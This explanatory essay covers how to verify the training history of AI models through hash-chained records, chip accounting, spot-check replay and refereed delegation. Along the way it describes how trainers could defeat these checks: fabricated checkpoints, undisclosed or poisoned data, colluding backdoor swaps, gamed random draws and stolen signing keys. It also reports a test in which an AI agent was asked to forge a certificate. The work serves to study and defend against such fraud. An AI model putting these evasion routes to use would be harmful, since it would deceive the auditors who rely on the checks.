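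The hospital can also trace a problem to a stage. Suppose the released model recites questions from the medical examination of 1 June. The hospital checks C's files against W_C, B's against W_B and A's against W_A, then gives all three models the same prompts. If B's model recites the questions and A's does not, the questions probably entered during B's stage. B must then open its data commitment. If B cannot produce texts that match data_B, the mismatch between record and data is in B's stage. If the texts match but contain no examination questions, the hospital has good reason to suspect that B trained on something else. These checks work only if the trainers have kept their files and salts, so the contract should say how long to keep them.

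### Why a valid chain can contain random bytes

The hospital's suspicion about B concerns the fourth claim, correct computation. Write xᵢ for the checkpoint at the end of stage i, and Tᵢ for the whole stage, meaning every step F with the data, settings and seeds that the trainer stated. The trainer claims that

xᵢ = Tᵢ(xᵢ₋₁)

To verify the chain, the hospital checks that:

1. each record is the hash of its listed items and contains the previous record;
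2. each stage's input commitment equals the previous stage's output commitment;
3. the signatures are valid and the records match their anchors.

These checks use only hashes and signatures, and every string of bytes has a hash, so anyone can choose arbitrary strings x₁, x₂ and x₃, commit to them, and file records that pass. For a given input, data and settings, only one output is correct, or a narrow range if the hardware rounds differently. Any other string also passes, so a valid chain does not prove that the equation holds.

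Suppose B does no training. It files a plan in May, waits six weeks, and fills a 140-gigabyte file from a random number generator. It labels the file its final checkpoint, commits to it, and signs and anchors r_B. C hashes the file, finds that the hash matches W_B, and signs a receipt. All of the hospital's checks on the chain then succeed.

C would discover this fraud at the first prompt, because the file would produce gibberish. A more careful B would run one per cent of the promised steps, or add undisclosed texts to the ones it committed to. The model would then work, and the chain would still be valid. If B opened the commitments, the hospital could confirm that it has the texts and weights B recorded, but not that those texts produced those weights. A stronger hash function or more witnesses would not prove this either, because none of the checks computes any part of Tᵢ.

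The chain makes B's false account easier to test, because B has named particular texts, settings and weights and cannot switch to others once someone starts checking.

### What EU law presumes about a ledger

A court in the European Union may give the chain legal weight under the revised eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification and related services. The regulation defines an electronic ledger as a sequence of data records that ensures their integrity and the accuracy of their chronological order. A ledger is "qualified" if one or more officially approved providers run it, it establishes where each record came from, it keeps the records in a unique order, and it makes any later change immediately detectable.

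Records in a qualified ledger have a presumption of "their unique and accurate sequential chronological ordering and of their integrity". A presumption normally shifts the burden of proof, so if B disputed that r_A came before r_B, B would have to prove the order wrong. Records in other ledgers have no such presumption, but a court may not reject them solely because they are electronic or because the ledger is not qualified.

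The regulation does not presume that a record is true. In the recitals to the amending act, the European Union gives ledger providers the task of ascertaining that data enter the ledger in sequence, but not that the data are true. By contrast, providers who issue qualified attestations of personal attributes, such as a professional qualification, should ensure "with complete certainty" that the attributes are correct.

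The European Commission adopted technical rules for qualified ledgers on 16 December 2025. According to the text reproduced in iGrant.io's *eIDAS*, providers must order the records with hash lists or hash trees, using SHA-256 or a hash function whose output is at least as long. Users must sign or seal their records under qualified certificates. The trainers' chain could meet these rules if a qualified provider ran the log. But if the trainers filed only commitments, the presumption would cover only those, and the hospital would still have to match them to files.

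### False entries and fitted plans

B can sign a false record on the day it finishes, and no one will be able to detect the falsehood from the chain alone. If B claims to have run 80,000 steps but ran only 800, a verifier can test the claim by repeating the work. But a verifier can't use this method to test claims about the outside world, such as a claim that patients agreed to the use of their records.

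A plan commitment helps a little because B must decide what to claim before it knows the result. The witnesses who co-sign the log do not help, since they never see the files. Someone with independent figures on B's hardware could catch a crude lie, such as a claim of more computation than B's chips could have performed in the time.

A trainer might also write the plan after finishing the run, but the seed rule described earlier prevents this by taking the seed from a later Bitcoin block. Committing in advance also makes it harder to invent a false history for a real checkpoint, because a trainer cannot commit to a history that ends at certain weights before it knows what those weights will be (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*).

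Shavit adds that this is difficult in online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The training data do not exist when the run starts, so the trainer cannot commit to them in advance. It could instead commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the seeds, and log each batch of attempts as the model produces it. A verifier would then have more to repeat, because it would also have to check the attempts.

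### Unrecorded stages and private chains

The continuity check compares only what trainers chose to enter. C could buy a fine-tuned model from D and file it as its own work, and the record would show no gap between B and C. Similarly, A could copy a rival's trained model and record it as W₀, the supposedly random initial weights.

Shavit proposes requiring trainers to generate the initial weights from a short seed with a known pseudorandom generator. The hospital can then recompute W₀ and compare it with A's commitment. A cannot pass off a copied model as its initial weights, because billions of trained weights will not fit into a short seed. The hospital cannot use this check for later stages such as C's, which start from a trained model.

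A trainer can also keep several chains and publish one. This is not equivocation, because every reader sees the same published chain. Suppose C fine-tunes B's model twenty times, keeps a careful record of each run, and releases only the run that did best on the hospital's safety test. If an unsafe model passes the test by luck one time in twenty, C has good odds. With twenty tries, the chance that at least one passes is

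1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The published chain may be entirely accurate, but a pass means much less than the hospital thinks.

Plan commitments alone do not prevent this, because C can anchor twenty salted plans anonymously and later reveal only one. The hospital can insist that C file every plan under C's own key in one agreed log, and witnesses can stop the log's operator from hiding entries. If each plan also takes its seed from a later block, C gets one official result per plan, and the hospital can count the plans. C may still test settings in private, but it can't choose the luckiest seed in advance. C could also register plans in other companies' names, so the hospital needs to know who is behind each key.

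### Accounting for the chips

None of these measures reveals a run that C never mentions. Shavit notes that companies could publish hashed histories of their large training runs without proving that they had trained no undisclosed models. An inspector looking for such models has to start from the hardware.

Under the 2023 proposal, each specialised AI chip would copy the weights in its memory at random moments and store a hash of them. Its owner would have to explain every hash by producing the history of a training run that led to those weights. Governments would keep a directory of chip owners, so that inspectors could pick chips at random and notice if an owner had left some out.

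Shavit works out how many chips the inspectors would have to examine. Take an owner with 100,000 chips, each of which stores a hash every ten days on average, and a secret run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. On NVIDIA's H100 chip, Shavit's reference model, that is about 115,000 days of work for one chip. Finishing the run in 30 days would occupy about 3,820 chips, or 3.8 per cent of the total. A chip used for the whole month has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one hash from the run (1 − e⁻³). Each random inspection therefore finds evidence with a probability of about 3.6 per cent, and

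(1 − 0.036)⁶³ ≈ 0.10

so 63 inspections a month would catch the run nine times in ten.

C's private fine-tuning runs are much smaller. If one used eight chips for a day, those chips would store an average of 0.8 hashes in total, and about 45 per cent of the time (e⁻⁰·⁸) they would store none. Inspecting every chip C owns would therefore miss nearly half of such runs. Shavit acknowledges that the framework does not cover small-scale training. It might catch an undisclosed pretraining run by A, but it offers the hospital little help with C.

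Governments have not built this system, but later proposals reuse parts of it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Shavit for tracking chips from the factory and for rerunning declared training. They report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres locates only 15 per cent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden capacity the weakest point, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and satellites may miss those that use less than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s.

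Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require ways to check whether exported chips have been diverted. In November, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reported that legislators were negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill. The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who co-sponsors the bill says NVIDIA told him it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Even if the bill passes, knowing where a chip is will not show what it is computing.

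*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power, with outside auditors checking the figures. If C's recorded runs accounted for only a third of the computing power it reported allocating to fine-tuning, the hospital would know to ask about the rest.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a device on every network link into a data centre to hash and timestamp all the traffic. An inspector could later pick a hash and demand the data behind it. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random demands would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it. They have not yet built the device, and the design relies on another system to repeat the computations and does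 not look for undeclared chips. C could still run its private trials in a small unmonitored data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the same possibility for covert research.

### Neighbours who collude

The handover protocol works because A and B have opposing interests. A wants proof of what it delivered, and B does not want to sign for the wrong file, so the receipt loses its value as evidence if the two cooperate.

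Suppose A trains two models, one clean and one with a backdoor. A records the clean model as W_A but secretly gives B the backdoored one. B signs a receipt for W_A, records W_A as its input, and trains from the backdoored model. The continuity check passes because both trainers recorded the same 32-byte hash. Plan commitments do not expose the swap because A and B can agree on it before they file their plans. The log's witnesses cannot detect it either, because they do not see the weights. Chip accounting might reveal A's extra training run if it was large.

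Even if A and B agree on a false story in May, the anchors prevent them from changing in July what they filed in May. They also have to produce a file that matches W_A if the hospital asks for one. An outsider who has that file and B's texts can repeat B's stage from the clean model, and the result will not match the model that B recorded.

### PeerReview and the step from records to accountability

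In *PeerReview*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) combined tamper-evident logs with repeated computation for networks of computers whose owners do not trust one another. They call a system accountable if its records eventually expose a computer that misbehaves and can disprove false accusations against one that does not.

Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. PeerReview then works as follows:

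1. The sender of a message logs it and attaches a signed copy of the latest hash. The receiver logs the message and returns a signed hash of its own, much as B returns a receipt to A.
2. Every computer has a set of witnesses. Others send them the signed hashes they have received from it, and the witnesses demand the stretch of log that connects those hashes. A computer that keeps two versions of its log cannot supply one.
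3. The witnesses load a saved state from the log, run a reference copy of the program on the logged inputs, and compare the outputs with the logged ones.

The last step adds a check that the trainers' chain lacks. Because the program must be deterministic, a different output proves a fault, and anyone can repeat the test. In training, the saved state would be a checkpoint and the program would be F. B's random bytes would fail this test immediately. A and B could not hide their swapped model either, provided at least one honest witness repeated B's stage.

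In one test, Haeberlen and colleagues set three computers in an email network to report falsely that a stored item did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply. If a computer does not answer, the witnesses only mark it as suspected, because it may just be slow, and they remove the mark once it answers. The hospital could treat B the same way if B refused to open its data commitment.

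Some false records would go undetected even with this. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its program may process the false reading correctly, so the witnesses would need readings from another station nearby to find the error. B's statement that patients agreed to the use of their records is an input of this kind.

Repeating everything also takes a lot of computation. When the researchers gave each of four file servers two witnesses from among the others, each server's capacity fell to about a third, because it had to repeat the work of two others as well as its own. Two witnesses who repeated all of A's pretraining would likewise triple the computation needed for it.

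Determinism is the harder requirement. The researchers had to change 467 lines of Linux so that file storage would behave identically each time. Ordinary GPU training gives different weights on different hardware, so a witness who applied PeerReview's test unchanged would sometimes find an honest trainer at fault.

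## Checking committed steps by running them again

PeerReview requires witnesses to repeat every computation and get identical results, which is too strict for checking A's pretraining. In a spot-check, the verifier instead replays a random sample of the recorded steps and accepts results that are close enough to the recorded ones. The trainer cannot change a checkpoint after the verifier picks it, because the chain already holds a commitment to it.

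### Training logs in 2021 and 2023

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a scheme in which the trainer saves the weights every k steps and logs which examples went into each batch, hashes of those examples, and the settings. The verifier loads one saved set of weights, runs the next k steps on the same batches, and measures how far its result is from the next saved weights. Those steps pass if the distance is within the tolerance, which is the largest difference the verifier will attribute to hardware noise. For a run with AdamW, the trainer would also have to log the optimizer state.

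The verifier has to replay short stretches of training because rounding differences accumulate. The researchers trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps and measured replay error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. When they replayed the run one saved step at a time, the largest error was about 0.001. When they repeated the whole run with the same initial weights and batches, the error was 0.955, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Deterministic software settings reduced this error only to 0.569.

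The scheme also covers models built on other models, because a trainer who starts from existing weights must supply an earlier log for those weights. If model C were built on B, and B on A, C's log would depend on B's, and B's on A's. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later research showed that a dishonest trainer could produce logs that pass the check with less computation than honest training requires.

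In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, asked which data had gone into a model. Their trainer gives the verifier the data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The verifier replays only suspicious segments, meaning the stretches between one checkpoint and the next. To find them, it first runs a cheap test on every segment, which relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers examples it has just seen. For an example d and weights W, they define memorisation as

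M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where the loss measures the model's prediction error. If B really trained on d between its sixth and seventh checkpoints, M should jump at the seventh. The verifier only has to run the model to compute M, which is cheaper than training it, and a sample of 1 per cent of the examples is enough. The trainer must also derive its random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples, so changing a single bit of the data would change both.

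Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. The tests used 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training. The tests detected transcripts that joined two different runs and segments in which the trainer had skipped some of the declared data.

The memorisation test cannot find undeclared text, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. A large addition moves the weights unusually far during a segment, which the verifier can notice, but a small one does not. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small direct changes to the weights. If B slipped a few hundred examination questions into its medical texts, the hospital would probably have to replay the segment trained on them to find out.

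### How many segments to replay

Call a segment false if the declared steps do not lead from its committed start to its committed end. Suppose a share s of the segments is false, the verifier draws k different segments at random, and every false one fails the replay. The first draw lands on a true segment with probability 1 − s. If it does, the remaining segments contain a slightly higher share of false ones, so each later draw lands on a true segment with a probability of at most 1 − s. Therefore

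Pr(run passes) ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ

If a tenth of the segments are false, ten draws let the run through up to 35 per cent of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. To get this below 5 per cent, the verifier needs

k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

so it must draw 29 segments. The same formula gives these values for other shares:

| Share of false segments | Chance of passing ten draws | Draws needed for a chance below 5% |
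|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

These numbers do not grow with the length of the run, which makes spot-checks attractive for long runs. A run as long as Open-1B's, at 80,957 steps, divides into 1,620 segments of 50 steps. Drawing 29 of them means replaying 1,450 steps, or 1.8 per cent of the training.

The hospital is much less likely to catch B if B alters only one segment. It must draw that segment, and with 29 draws out of 1,620 the chance is again 1.8 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have to replay 95 per cent of the run. Nguyen and colleagues calculate a chance of between 1.5 and 12 per cent for their own, much shorter runs.

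B may need to cheat in only one segment. Suppose it trains on undisclosed texts for 50 steps and then continues honestly from the altered weights. All the later segments replay correctly, because each starts from the weights B committed to, yet the effect of the undisclosed texts may persist in the released model. Spot-checks are therefore good at catching a trainer who skips much of the work but likely to miss one who adds a few poisoned examples.

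The hospital should also draw segments from each stage separately. If C's fine-tuning made up 1 per cent of the steps in the model's history, 29 draws from the whole history would include a segment of C's only about one time in four.

The length of the segments also affects how much storage and computation the check needs. At 700 gigabytes per full checkpoint, saving the hospital's model every 50 steps would take about 1.1 petabytes. Fifty checkpoints would fit in 35 terabytes, but each segment would then be about 1,600 steps long. If five of the 50 segments were false, the hospital would have to replay 22 segments, or 44 per cent of the training, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment.

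### Why the draws must stay secret

If B learned, before committing to its segments, which ones the hospital would draw, it could train those honestly and fabricate the others. In SciCheck, the scheme by Nguyen and colleagues, the trainer commits to its checkpoints one epoch at a time. The hash of the next block on a public ledger then determines which segments the trainer must keep for checking.

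Nguyen and colleagues point out that the number of draws in this arrangement is fixed, so once they have all appeared, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can safely invent it. The bound (1 − s)ᵏ holds only if the trainer cannot see any draws until it has committed the whole run. But then it has to keep every checkpoint until the end, which for the hospital's model means storing the 1.1 petabytes.

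They suggest a way around this but have not implemented it. The verifier could check each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the trainer could not use the draws in one epoch to predict later ones. In a long run with an average of ten checks, a trainer who invented a tenth of the segments would pass with probability about e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. This is almost the same as with ten fixed draws, and the trainer could still delete unchecked segments as it went.

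Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, also prefer to start checking after training has finished, because a trainer who sees checks during the run may learn how often the verifier checks and which parts it favours. If a client has to start early, they recommend changing the sampling strategy often, or sampling uniformly so that there are no preferences for the trainer to learn.

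The hospital must also choose a source of randomness that B cannot influence. If it derived the draws from B's commitment alone, B could keep changing a salt and recomputing the draws until they missed every false segment. With a tenth of the segments false and 29 draws, B would need only about 21 attempts on average. Using a block hash that appears after B has anchored its commitment prevents this, because B would then have to anchor a new entry for each attempt.

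Those entries have to count against B, because a run with a 35 per cent chance of passing ten draws has about a 72 per cent chance of passing at least once in three submissions.

### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance that is too tight rejects honest trainers, and one that is too loose accepts dishonest ones. Nguyen and colleagues measure the error of a replayed segment as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

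where w is the committed start, w′ is the committed end, ŵ is the verifier's own result, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between two sets of weights. The error is thus the gap between the two results as a share of the distance the weights moved during the segment. If B did no training and committed the same weights as start and end, e would be exactly 1.

The right limit on the gap between the two results depends on what the gap is divided by. Suppose the weights have a total length of 100, the segment moves them by 0.1, and the two results are 0.05 apart. The gap is half of the movement but only 0.05 per cent of the weights' length. Jin and colleagues divide by the size of the recorded values, so a verifier who uses their measure needs a much smaller limit than one who divides by the movement.

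The verifier in SciCheck sets the error limit, or tolerance, by replaying segments of its own honest run and multiplying the largest error by ten. The tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 for one of the three kinds of network tested, an image classifier whose operations were not reproducible on a GPU. At 0.84, a trainer's result can be wrong by most of the segment's movement and still pass. In one case, the trainer had computed only the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the segment passed because the error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65. The bound (1 − s)ᵏ doesn't account for this, because it holds only if every false segment fails.

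The same spot-check wrongly rejected 3 per cent of honest runs of that classifier. If each of three honest stages had a 3 per cent chance of failing, about 9 per cent of honest three-stage histories would contain a failure. The hospital should therefore treat one failed segment as a reason to investigate. Training that replays identically on different hardware avoids this problem, because the verifier can compare hashes without needing a tolerance.

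Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make harmful changes small enough to fall within the tolerance. They searched for the smallest weight changes that would plant a backdoor or change the answer to one chosen input, and found that even these were orders of magnitude larger than the replay errors in training. This result covers only the attacks they tried, so it doesn't rule out smaller harmful changes. When they checked a finished model's answers instead of its training, the tolerance needed for 16-bit arithmetic was too loose to rule out harmful changes. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic reduced the replay errors by three to four orders of magnitude, and they consider 32-bit the minimum precision for checking answers.

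### SciCheck's tests on small models

In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues combine the spot-check with a statistical test. The trainer reports at least 14 statistics for every batch, such as the size of the gradient and the change in the loss. The verifier trains a reference model under the same plan and looks for differences between the two sets of statistics.

Tests of the scheme covered 2,700 training runs. The networks had about 100,000 to 500,000 weights and learned to classify particle-physics data, tell cats from dogs, or reconstruct handwritten digits. Some trainers were honest, while others reversed part of the gradient, trained on corrupted examples, or skipped 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the steps and invented the missing records.

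The researchers scored the results by F1, which combines the share of cheats caught with the share of rejections that were correct. A perfect score is 1, and rejecting every run would have scored 0.40. SciCheck scored 0.966 on the physics data, 0.906 on cats and dogs, and 0.976 on digits. It rejected 4.4 per cent of the honest cat-and-dog runs and none of the honest physics or digit runs.

The spot-check alone performed as well as the full scheme on two of the networks and slightly better on the third. No statistical detector could separate invented records from genuine ones much better than chance, because the trainer supplies the statistics and can copy them from real training. Replay caught every run with reversed gradients or corrupted examples, since these affected every segment. When the trainer had invented only a tenth of the run, between 31 and 49 per cent of runs passed ten draws,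 compared with a bound of 35 per cent. The excess came mostly from unlucky draws on the cat-and-dog network.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, which would rule it out for the hospital. The reference run took up most of that time, while the spot-check took at most 1.4 seconds per submission. Dropping the statistical test would have reduced accuracy only a little in these experiments, but the verifier would still have needed some honest segments of its own to calibrate the tolerance.

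The results provide little evidence about language models, because the hospital's model has about 140,000 times as many weights as the largest network in the tests. Nguyen and colleagues had no working ledger to supply the draws, so they picked the segments at the start of each run. They also did not test trainers who design their records to pass replay.

A spot-check also needs a continuity check, which SciCheck lacks, to confirm that each interval starts from the state where the previous one ended. The design in *OVIG* (2026) ensures this by having the trainer commit to one ordered sequence of states, so that consecutive intervals share an endpoint. A committee replays an interval and computes gradients both at the endpoint it reached and at the endpoint the trainer committed to. With either design, the hospital must also check that the last committed state is the released model.

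### Recording only the edges of a block

Jin and colleagues consider a client who sends its data to a cloud company and may never see the resulting weights. C might buy fine-tuning this way. C cannot replay anything on its own machines, so the replay must happen at the cloud company, inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it ran. The environment in their tests had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little to train a large language model.

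Their system, AFTUNE, therefore divides the computation by layers as well as by steps. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer passes its outputs, called activations, up to the next, and during training the gradients travel back down. A block might cover four layers for eight steps. To replay it, the isolated program needs only what crossed the block's edges:

- the activations and gradients at its lowest and highest layer, for each step
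- the weights and optimizer state of its layers before the first step and after the last

The provider hashes and stores these values but not the ones in between, which the program can recompute. Neighbouring blocks share an edge, so one hash serves both and the blocks form a continuous record. The record starts with a hash of the base model, which the provider published before agreeing to the job, and hashes of the training data, which the client computed itself.

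Jin and colleagues measured the cost of recording 2,048 training examples on two language models:

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Extra training time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB |

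These figures are for a simple optimizer, stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, the extra time for the 8-billion-weight model with blocks of four layers and eight steps rose from 21 to 33 per cent, and the storage rose from 146 to 207 gigabytes. The larger model did not fit on the hardware used with AdamW. Storage grows in proportion to the number of steps, so ten times as many examples would need about ten times the space.

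Checking a block is slow compared with training. For the smaller model, the isolated program took 48 seconds to check one block of four layers and eight steps, after up to 15 seconds of preparation, while ordinary training on all 2,048 examples took 63 seconds. A client can check several blocks in parallel without using the provider's GPUs, but checking all of them would take far more machine time than the training did.

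Jin and colleagues calculated how often a client would catch different kinds of cheating. If the provider skipped half the steps, a client who checked 5 per cent of the blocks would notice 99.3 per cent of the time. If the provider altered 10 per cent of the weights at a single step, a client who checked half the blocks would miss it half the time. Clients can improve their chances by choosing blocks to suit the suspected fraud. A client who suspects undeclared data can concentrate on the lowest layers, where that data enters. In one case with 1,401 poisoned examples, checking a tenth of the input blocks would expose them 90 per cent of the time.

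Their claim that comparing hashes is enough to expose skipped steps is true only if the provider made up hashes with no data behind them. If the provider instead stores made-up values and hashes those, the hashes will match, and only recomputing the block will reveal the fraud.

### Replaying steps during training

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move most of the checking to the trainer's own computers. A recording program runs alongside the training and replays about 1 per cent of the steps as they happen. The buyer receives a certificate and does not have to replay anything. For each step:

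1. The program records short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state, and hashes of the batch.
2. The trainer runs the step, and the program records fingerprints of the result.
3. The program computes a random-looking number from these entries and from secret values that it keeps from the trainer. If the number falls in the lowest 1 per cent, the program restores the starting state, runs the declared step itself and compares the results.
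4. The program signs the entry, which includes a hash of the previous entry. It uses each signing key once and derives the next key from it.

The verifier checks the signatures and the hash links. It also checks continuity by comparing the fingerprints at the end of each step with those at the start of the next. An attempt that the trainer abandons counts as a failure, so the trainer cannot keep restarting until it gets favorable draws.

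Hashing all the weights after every step would take too long, so the program hashes a smaller summary that Liu and Sharma call a sketch. It multiplies each table of weights by a fixed matrix Q that has fewer columns than rows. Suppose a row has three weights and Q reduces them to one number proportional to their sum. Raising one weight by 0.1 changes the sketch, but raising one and lowering another by the same amount does not. Liu and Sharma prove that if the sketch keeps l numbers per row, a change to a row that leaves its sketch the same must alter at least l + 1 of the row's weights.

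When the program replays a step, it compares the whole optimizer state, the sketch and one randomly chosen weight. It usually doesn't replay a given step, so a single false step escapes detection at least 99 per cent of the time. A trainer who falsified 299 steps would escape detection less than 5 per cent of the time if replaying any one of them always exposed the fraud.

The proven guarantee is much weaker for a change that the sketch does not detect. The program then catches the change only if it happens to check one of the altered weights, so the chance of detection is 1 per cent multiplied by the share of weights that changed. If the trainer altered a few dozen weights out of two billion, that chance would be practically zero. For such changes, Liu and Sharma rely on experiments. They used an optimizer to search for changes to a model of 100 million weights that would escape the sketch,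 and report that the sketch detected every change that meaningfully affected the model's output.

In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, training on two GPUs with 1 per cent of the steps replayed took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The overhead is this low partly because the program can copy data while the GPUs are waiting for each other.

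The hospital could use the certificate to check whether the exact wording of an examination question appears in any recorded batch, because the certificate contains a hash for every passage of a certain length in the training data. A reworded question would have different hashes, so this check could miss it. To rerun steps from B's stage, the hospital would also need the stage's complete starting state, including A's final weights, which A may not want to share.

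### A recording program in the trainer's hands

The certificate depends on a program that runs on B's computers and holds the signing keys. Liu and Sharma assume that B cannot imitate the program, extract its code or modify it without invalidating the certificate. They protect it with white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that someone who can read all of it still cannot recover its keys. The program must also share a Python interpreter with B's training script. It repeatedly checks that nobody has changed its functions and refuses certain risky operations, but Liu and Sharma describe this protection as "best-effort".

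If B got hold of the keys, it could sign entries for steps it never ran and report successful replays that never took place. All the signatures, links and fingerprints would match, and the hospital would again have a valid chain that might describe random bytes. Raising the replay rate from 1 to 50 per cent would not help, because B would control the replays.

Liu and Sharma say they did not commission a full security audit and do not claim the protection is exhaustively secure. They gave the packaged program to an AI agent running the Kimi K3 model and asked it to forge a certificate for a model with undeclared training data. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence of security, since a trainer with money at stake could spend months trying and use stronger models.

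Their security proof assumes a cryptographically secure link between the program and the certificate, rather than scrambled code. One example of such a link is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly. They did not use such a link for the timings, so the factor of 1.19 is the slowdown with the weaker protection.

The scrambled version may be good enough for the public leaderboard that Liu and Sharma run for research models, where the likely cheat is a careless or mildly dishonest researcher. The hospital has more to lose, so it could ask B to also keep some full checkpoints. After B has filed its certificate, the hospital could draw a few segments and replay them on a machine that B does not control.

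## Resolving disputes between trainers who report different results

If the hospital replays one of B's segments and gets different weights, B can say that the hospital made the mistake, and a judge then has to decide between them. A judge with enough computing power could repeat the whole stage, but then the hospital could have hired the judge to train the model in the first place.

Refereed delegation needs only a referee with little computing power. Two or more trainers run the same stage, and if their results differ, the referee works out who departed from the agreed program. The referee accepts the correct result as long as at least one trainer is honest. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces this reliance on a single honest party to work by Feige and colleagues in 1988. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published a protocol for ordinary computer programs in 2013, and Arun and colleagues adapted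 it to neural networks in their system, Verde.

### Searching for the point of divergence

Suppose the hospital hires a second trainer, E, to repeat B's stage of one million steps with the same starting checkpoint, data, settings and seeds. B and E report different final hashes. Since they began from the same state, there must be a step that they started with matching states and finished with different ones. That step has only one correct output, so at least one of them is wrong about it.

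The referee can find the step by binary search, comparing the two trainers' hashes at the midpoint of whatever stretch is still in doubt. If B falsified step 700,000, the search begins like this:

| Comparison | Checkpoint | Hashes | Steps still in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Same | 500,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Different | 250,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Same | 125,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Same | 62,500 |
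| 5 | 718,750 | Different | 31,250 |

Twenty comparisons are enough to narrow the dispute to a single step, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. B cannot confuse the search by copying some of E's later hashes, because the referee always keeps a stretch that starts where the trainers agree and ends where they disagree. Any such stretch contains a false step.

To answer every possible question at once, the trainers would need a hash for each of the million steps, which is expensive for a large model. In Verde they save only N checkpoints during training and create more if a dispute arises. Arun and colleagues also drop the binary search, because sending a hundred short hashes in one message is quicker than several rounds of questions. With N = 100, the dispute between B and E goes as follows:

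1. Both send their hashes for every 10,000th step. The hashes match at step 690,000 and differ at 700,000.
2. Both return to checkpoint 690,000, rerun 10,000 steps and send a hash for every 100th. The hashes match at 699,900 and differ at 700,000.
3. Both rerun those last 100 steps and send a hash for each one. The first difference is at step 700,000.

Each trainer has repeated 10,100 steps, or about 1 per cent of the stage. In general, the repeated share is

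1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

so with N = 20 it rises to about 5.3 per cent, but the trainers store only a fifth as much. For the hospital's model, at 700 gigabytes per full checkpoint, 20 checkpoints take up 14 terabytes and 100 take up 70.

### From one step to one operation

The referee could now run step 700,000 itself, but it would need the full checkpoint and a machine large enough to train the model. Verde therefore continues the search inside the step. A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, in a fixed order. For each operation, both trainers record its type, the source of its inputs, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hash from the first search is the root of a Merkle tree over these records, so neither trainer can change its records afterwards.

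The referee looks for the first entry on which B and E differ. What it does next depends on the difference:

- If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the model's specification.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to its source. For an input from the starting checkpoint, the honest trainer can supply a Merkle proof. For an input from an earlier operation, the referee looks up the output that both trainers recorded for it.
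- If they agree on the operation and its inputs but not its output, the referee computes that one operation.

Only the last case requires training arithmetic. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the resources required to run the model. Even the largest multiplications in a language model can be split into pieces that need only tens of megabytes of memory. If B had trained on undisclosed text at step 700,000, the first difference would probably be in the batch, and the referee could resolve the dispute from B's data commitment.

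The guarantee fails if both trainers are dishonest. If B and E cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one of them and accepts the other's false result. If they report the same false result, there is no dispute, so the referee never checks it. E could also skip the training and copy B's published hash, so both should file salted commitments to their results before either reveals anything. *MAGNET* (2026), a design for decentralised training, uses this kind of commit-and-reveal procedure for evaluation results.

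### Why the results must match in every bit

The search treats any difference between hashes as an error. If B and E were both honest but used different GPUs, the search would end at the first operation that the GPUs rounded differently, and the referee would find either B or E at fault.

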